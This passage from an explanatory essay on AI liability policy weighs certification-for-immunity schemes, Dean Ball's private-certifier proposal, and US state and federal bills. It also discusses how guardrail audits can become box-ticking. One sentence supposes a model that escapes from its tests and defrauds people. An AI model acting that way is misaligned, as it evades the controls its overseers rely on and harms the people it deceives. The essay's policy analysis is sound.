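The fourth rule is full immunity. The certificate ends the case, whatever the provider knew.

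The rules differ most in whether they encourage the provider to add the monitoring. Say it would cost $3 million and cut expected harm from $8 million to $3 million. For simplicity, assume that every victim sues and that courts would always clear a provider that had monitoring. The chances of winning are invented:

| Effect of the certificate | Chance that a victim wins without monitoring | Expected damages without monitoring | Does the provider add monitoring? |
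| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, though a breach would prove fault | 70% | $5.6 million | Yes |
| Evidence of care | 60% | $4.8 million | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption | 25% | $2 million | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | 0 | No |

The provider adds monitoring if victims would otherwise have more than a 37.5% chance of winning. A presumption therefore works much like ordinary evidence if victims can easily rebut it, and like immunity if they almost never rebut it.

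Immunity gives a provider the strongest reason to reach the standard, which could improve safety if many providers are far below it. But it also removes the liability that made a low standard safe in Shavell's model. In the example of the companion and the homework helper, the best combination was a basic standard with liability above it, for a total cost of 21. If meeting the basic standard brought immunity, the companion's provider would stop there and the total would rise to 27. A regulator offering immunity would do better to require strong guardrails from both providers, which is wasteful but brings the total to 23.5.

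### Ball's proposal for private certifiers

Dean Ball proposed a version of immunity in 2025, limited to harm that results from other people's misuse of a model. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private certifiers that are independent of the AI industry.
2. A provider can choose to apply to one of them. The certifier checks the provider against its own published safety and security standards and audits it every year.
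3. While the provider holds a certificate, victims can't bring tort claims against it over misuse by others.
4. The provider loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission audits the certifiers and can revoke the licence of a negligent one.

The protection would clearly cover a provider whose model helped a swindler. It is less clear whether it would apply in the boy's case, because he hurt nobody else, though a provider might argue that he misused the chatbot by breaking its terms of use. The protection would not cover a provider whose model escaped from its tests and defrauded people, or claims under consumer-protection and civil rights laws.

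Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators aren't liable for their customers' frauds. The comparison has the same weakness as Andrew Ng's comparison with electric motors. Ball's argument about who gets sued is better. A Chinese start-up launched Manus, an agent built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed an American, the easiest company for the victim to sue would have been Anthropic, however small its part in the harm.

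Ball also argues that negligence would amount to strict liability for downloadable models, since a provider could always have been more careful by keeping the model closed. This seems exaggerated, because negligence law requires only reasonable care, and a jury could accept that the benefits of publishing a model justified the risk.

The main objection is that certifiers would compete to be lenient, because providers would choose them. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the risky securities they created. Ball answers that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every provider that used it loses its protection, so careful companies have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

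That threat works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a provider $5 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $200 million. With a 1% chance of revocation each year, the expected loss is $2 million, so the provider chooses the lenient certifier. At 5%, the expected loss is $10 million, so the provider chooses a strict one. But a commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier used by the three largest providers, because doing so would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

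Immunity would also make it harder to discover that a certifier had been lax. In an ordinary lawsuit, lawyers could obtain the certifier's reports and compare them with the provider's own tests. Under Ball's proposal, most misuse cases would end before lawyers could obtain those documents, except where victims had grounds to allege something as serious as recklessness. Without those lawsuits, the commission would have to find evidence of lax certification itself.

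Voluntary certification may also miss judgment-proof providers, which have little reason to seek protection from damages they couldn't pay anyway.

Ball suggests a milder version in which certification brings only a rebuttable presumption, either for all claims or for harms above some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Applying the presumption to all claims would give victims a chance to expose a bad certifier. Ball acknowledges that it would also attract fewer providers.

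### Bills that offer protection

Legislators have proposed several ways to exchange safety measures for protection from lawsuits:

| Bill | Protection | What the developer has to do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Immunity for some errors when professionals use its AI to serve clients | Publish technical documents about the model | Congress has not passed it |
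| California's SB 813 (2025) | A defence against some claims for injury and property damage | Obtain certification from a private body | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 3444 (2026) | No liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026 |

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act has the most sensible scope. It would shield developers from liability for a model's errors when professionals use it, but not when a teenager talks to a chatbot alone. A doctor or engineer can check the model's answers and would remain responsible for doing so. Aircraft owners in a similar position became more careful after they lost the right to sue manufacturers. However, developers who owed nothing for these errors would have less reason to reduce them.

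SB 3444 offers protection from liability for harms too large for a provider to pay for, where deterrence is already weakest. Quartz (2026) reported that critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. An EU requirement or federal agreement might involve real testing, but publishing a protocol doesn't show that a guardrail works.

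OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land described this as a change from mostly opposing restrictive bills to promoting a bill that critics considered unusually permissive. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026).

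Both companies had a financial interest in their positions. OpenAI faces many lawsuits, and its investors would benefit from any limit on what it might owe. Anthropic has long barred people under 18 from using its chatbot, so liability for harm to children would probably cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. Ball also mentions that a co-founder of Anthropic helped write the paper on competing private regulators that inspired the certification proposal. Legislators shouldn't treat a company's support for a bill as independent evidence that the bill would improve safety, though none of this makes the arguments wrong.

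Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It requires annual independent audits of the safety practices behind the most advanced models, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. The law gives injured people no new right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*, so they must still rely on ordinary tort law. But an unfavorable audit could be useful evidence if they obtained it.

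### What protection would gain and lose

The best argument for protection is predictability. Ball fears that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first important AI standards, and that the facts of whichever cases reached them would determine what those standards covered. One bad ruling could delay the whole industry. With a published standard, providers know in advance what to build, which reduces the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues found could make companies too careful or too careless.

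Smaller developers could benefit most, because they can't spread legal costs over millions of customers. A start-up with $3 million might not survive a lawsuit that cost $2 million to defend, even if it won. But SB 3444 would not have helped that start-up, because the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations or more than $100 million of computing, according to the Illinois General Assembly. The cost of certification would also be harder for a small company to bear than for OpenAI.

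However, giving providers immunity for meeting a standard can keep the standard from improving. Suppose researchers find a much better way to detect danger in long conversations a year after a regulator approves the current filters. Under ordinary negligence law, a provider that ignored the discovery would find its decision harder to defend as competitors adopted the new method. A provider with immunity could wait until the regulator changed the standard, and might lobby against the change.

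Protection from liability also weakens the incentive that insurance gives providers to keep their filters strong. A provider that can't be held liable has little reason to buy liability cover, so no insurer tests its filters or charges it more when they are weak. Insurers have barely begun to do this for AI, and broad immunity would remove much of their reason to do it. A cap on damages or a rebuttable presumption would leave insurers some risk to price.

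The public seems to oppose exempting AI companies from liability. When the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, asked people in Illinois whether companies should get such an exemption, 90% opposed it, according to a WIRED report quoted by Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). But the question, as the group described it, did not mention any safety measures companies would have to take in return.

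### Federal plans to override state law

Congress can pre-empt state law, which means replacing it with a federal rule or preventing states from making their own. This matters for liability because tort law is mostly state law. The protection for medical devices that pass the FDA's strictest review comes from pre-emption.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. States could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

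That wording would probably leave ordinary negligence claims alone, because the duty to take reasonable care applies to everyone. It would threaten state laws written for AI more, such as one making developers strictly liable for what their models do. Families like the Raines could probably still sue, but states would have less freedom to try the stronger kinds of liability that Weil recommends.

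Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether a victim could sue a developer for breaking the new duty. Victims could be worse off than they are now if the bill eliminated state claims and let only the government enforce the duty.

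In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). States have kept passing their own AI laws despite a warning from President Trump (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge ahead*). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal law that replaced them would therefore remove safety requirements as well as differences between states, unless it included equally strong requirements.

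### When a guardrail becomes a box to tick

Inspectors can check that a guardrail exists more easily than they can check that it works. A provider could satisfy a rule requiring a crisis message by showing one whenever a user typed "suicide", even if the chatbot kept encouraging the user to depend on it. California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for suicidal users may have the same weakness, since a company can have a protocol and follow it badly.

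Measuring performance helps, but providers can prepare for a test that never changes. If a certifier used the same 1,000 dangerous messages every year, a provider could adjust its filter until it caught 98% of them, even if it caught only 60% of messages that expressed the same thoughts in different words. The certificate would show the 98% figure. To find the 60% figure, the certifier would have to keep its test messages secret, replace them often and include conversations that lasted for weeks.

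Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by how many injuries and other incidents their clients' models cause. This standard would be harder to meet with paperwork, but it would require a reliable count of incidents. The count would also have to be adjusted for the number and kind of users, or a certifier could improve its record by refusing companies that serve teenagers.

Liability can limit box-ticking if a certificate isn't a complete defense. A jury would ask what the filters did during the boy's forty nights of conversation, and the provider could not answer with the certificate alone. Knowing it may face that question gives a provider a reason to fix weaknesses the inspector missed.

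Illinois's audits could become a serious test or a formality. An auditor who only read a provider's safety policy would miss the weakness in long conversations, but one who ran such conversations and compared the results with the provider's own tests would probably find it.
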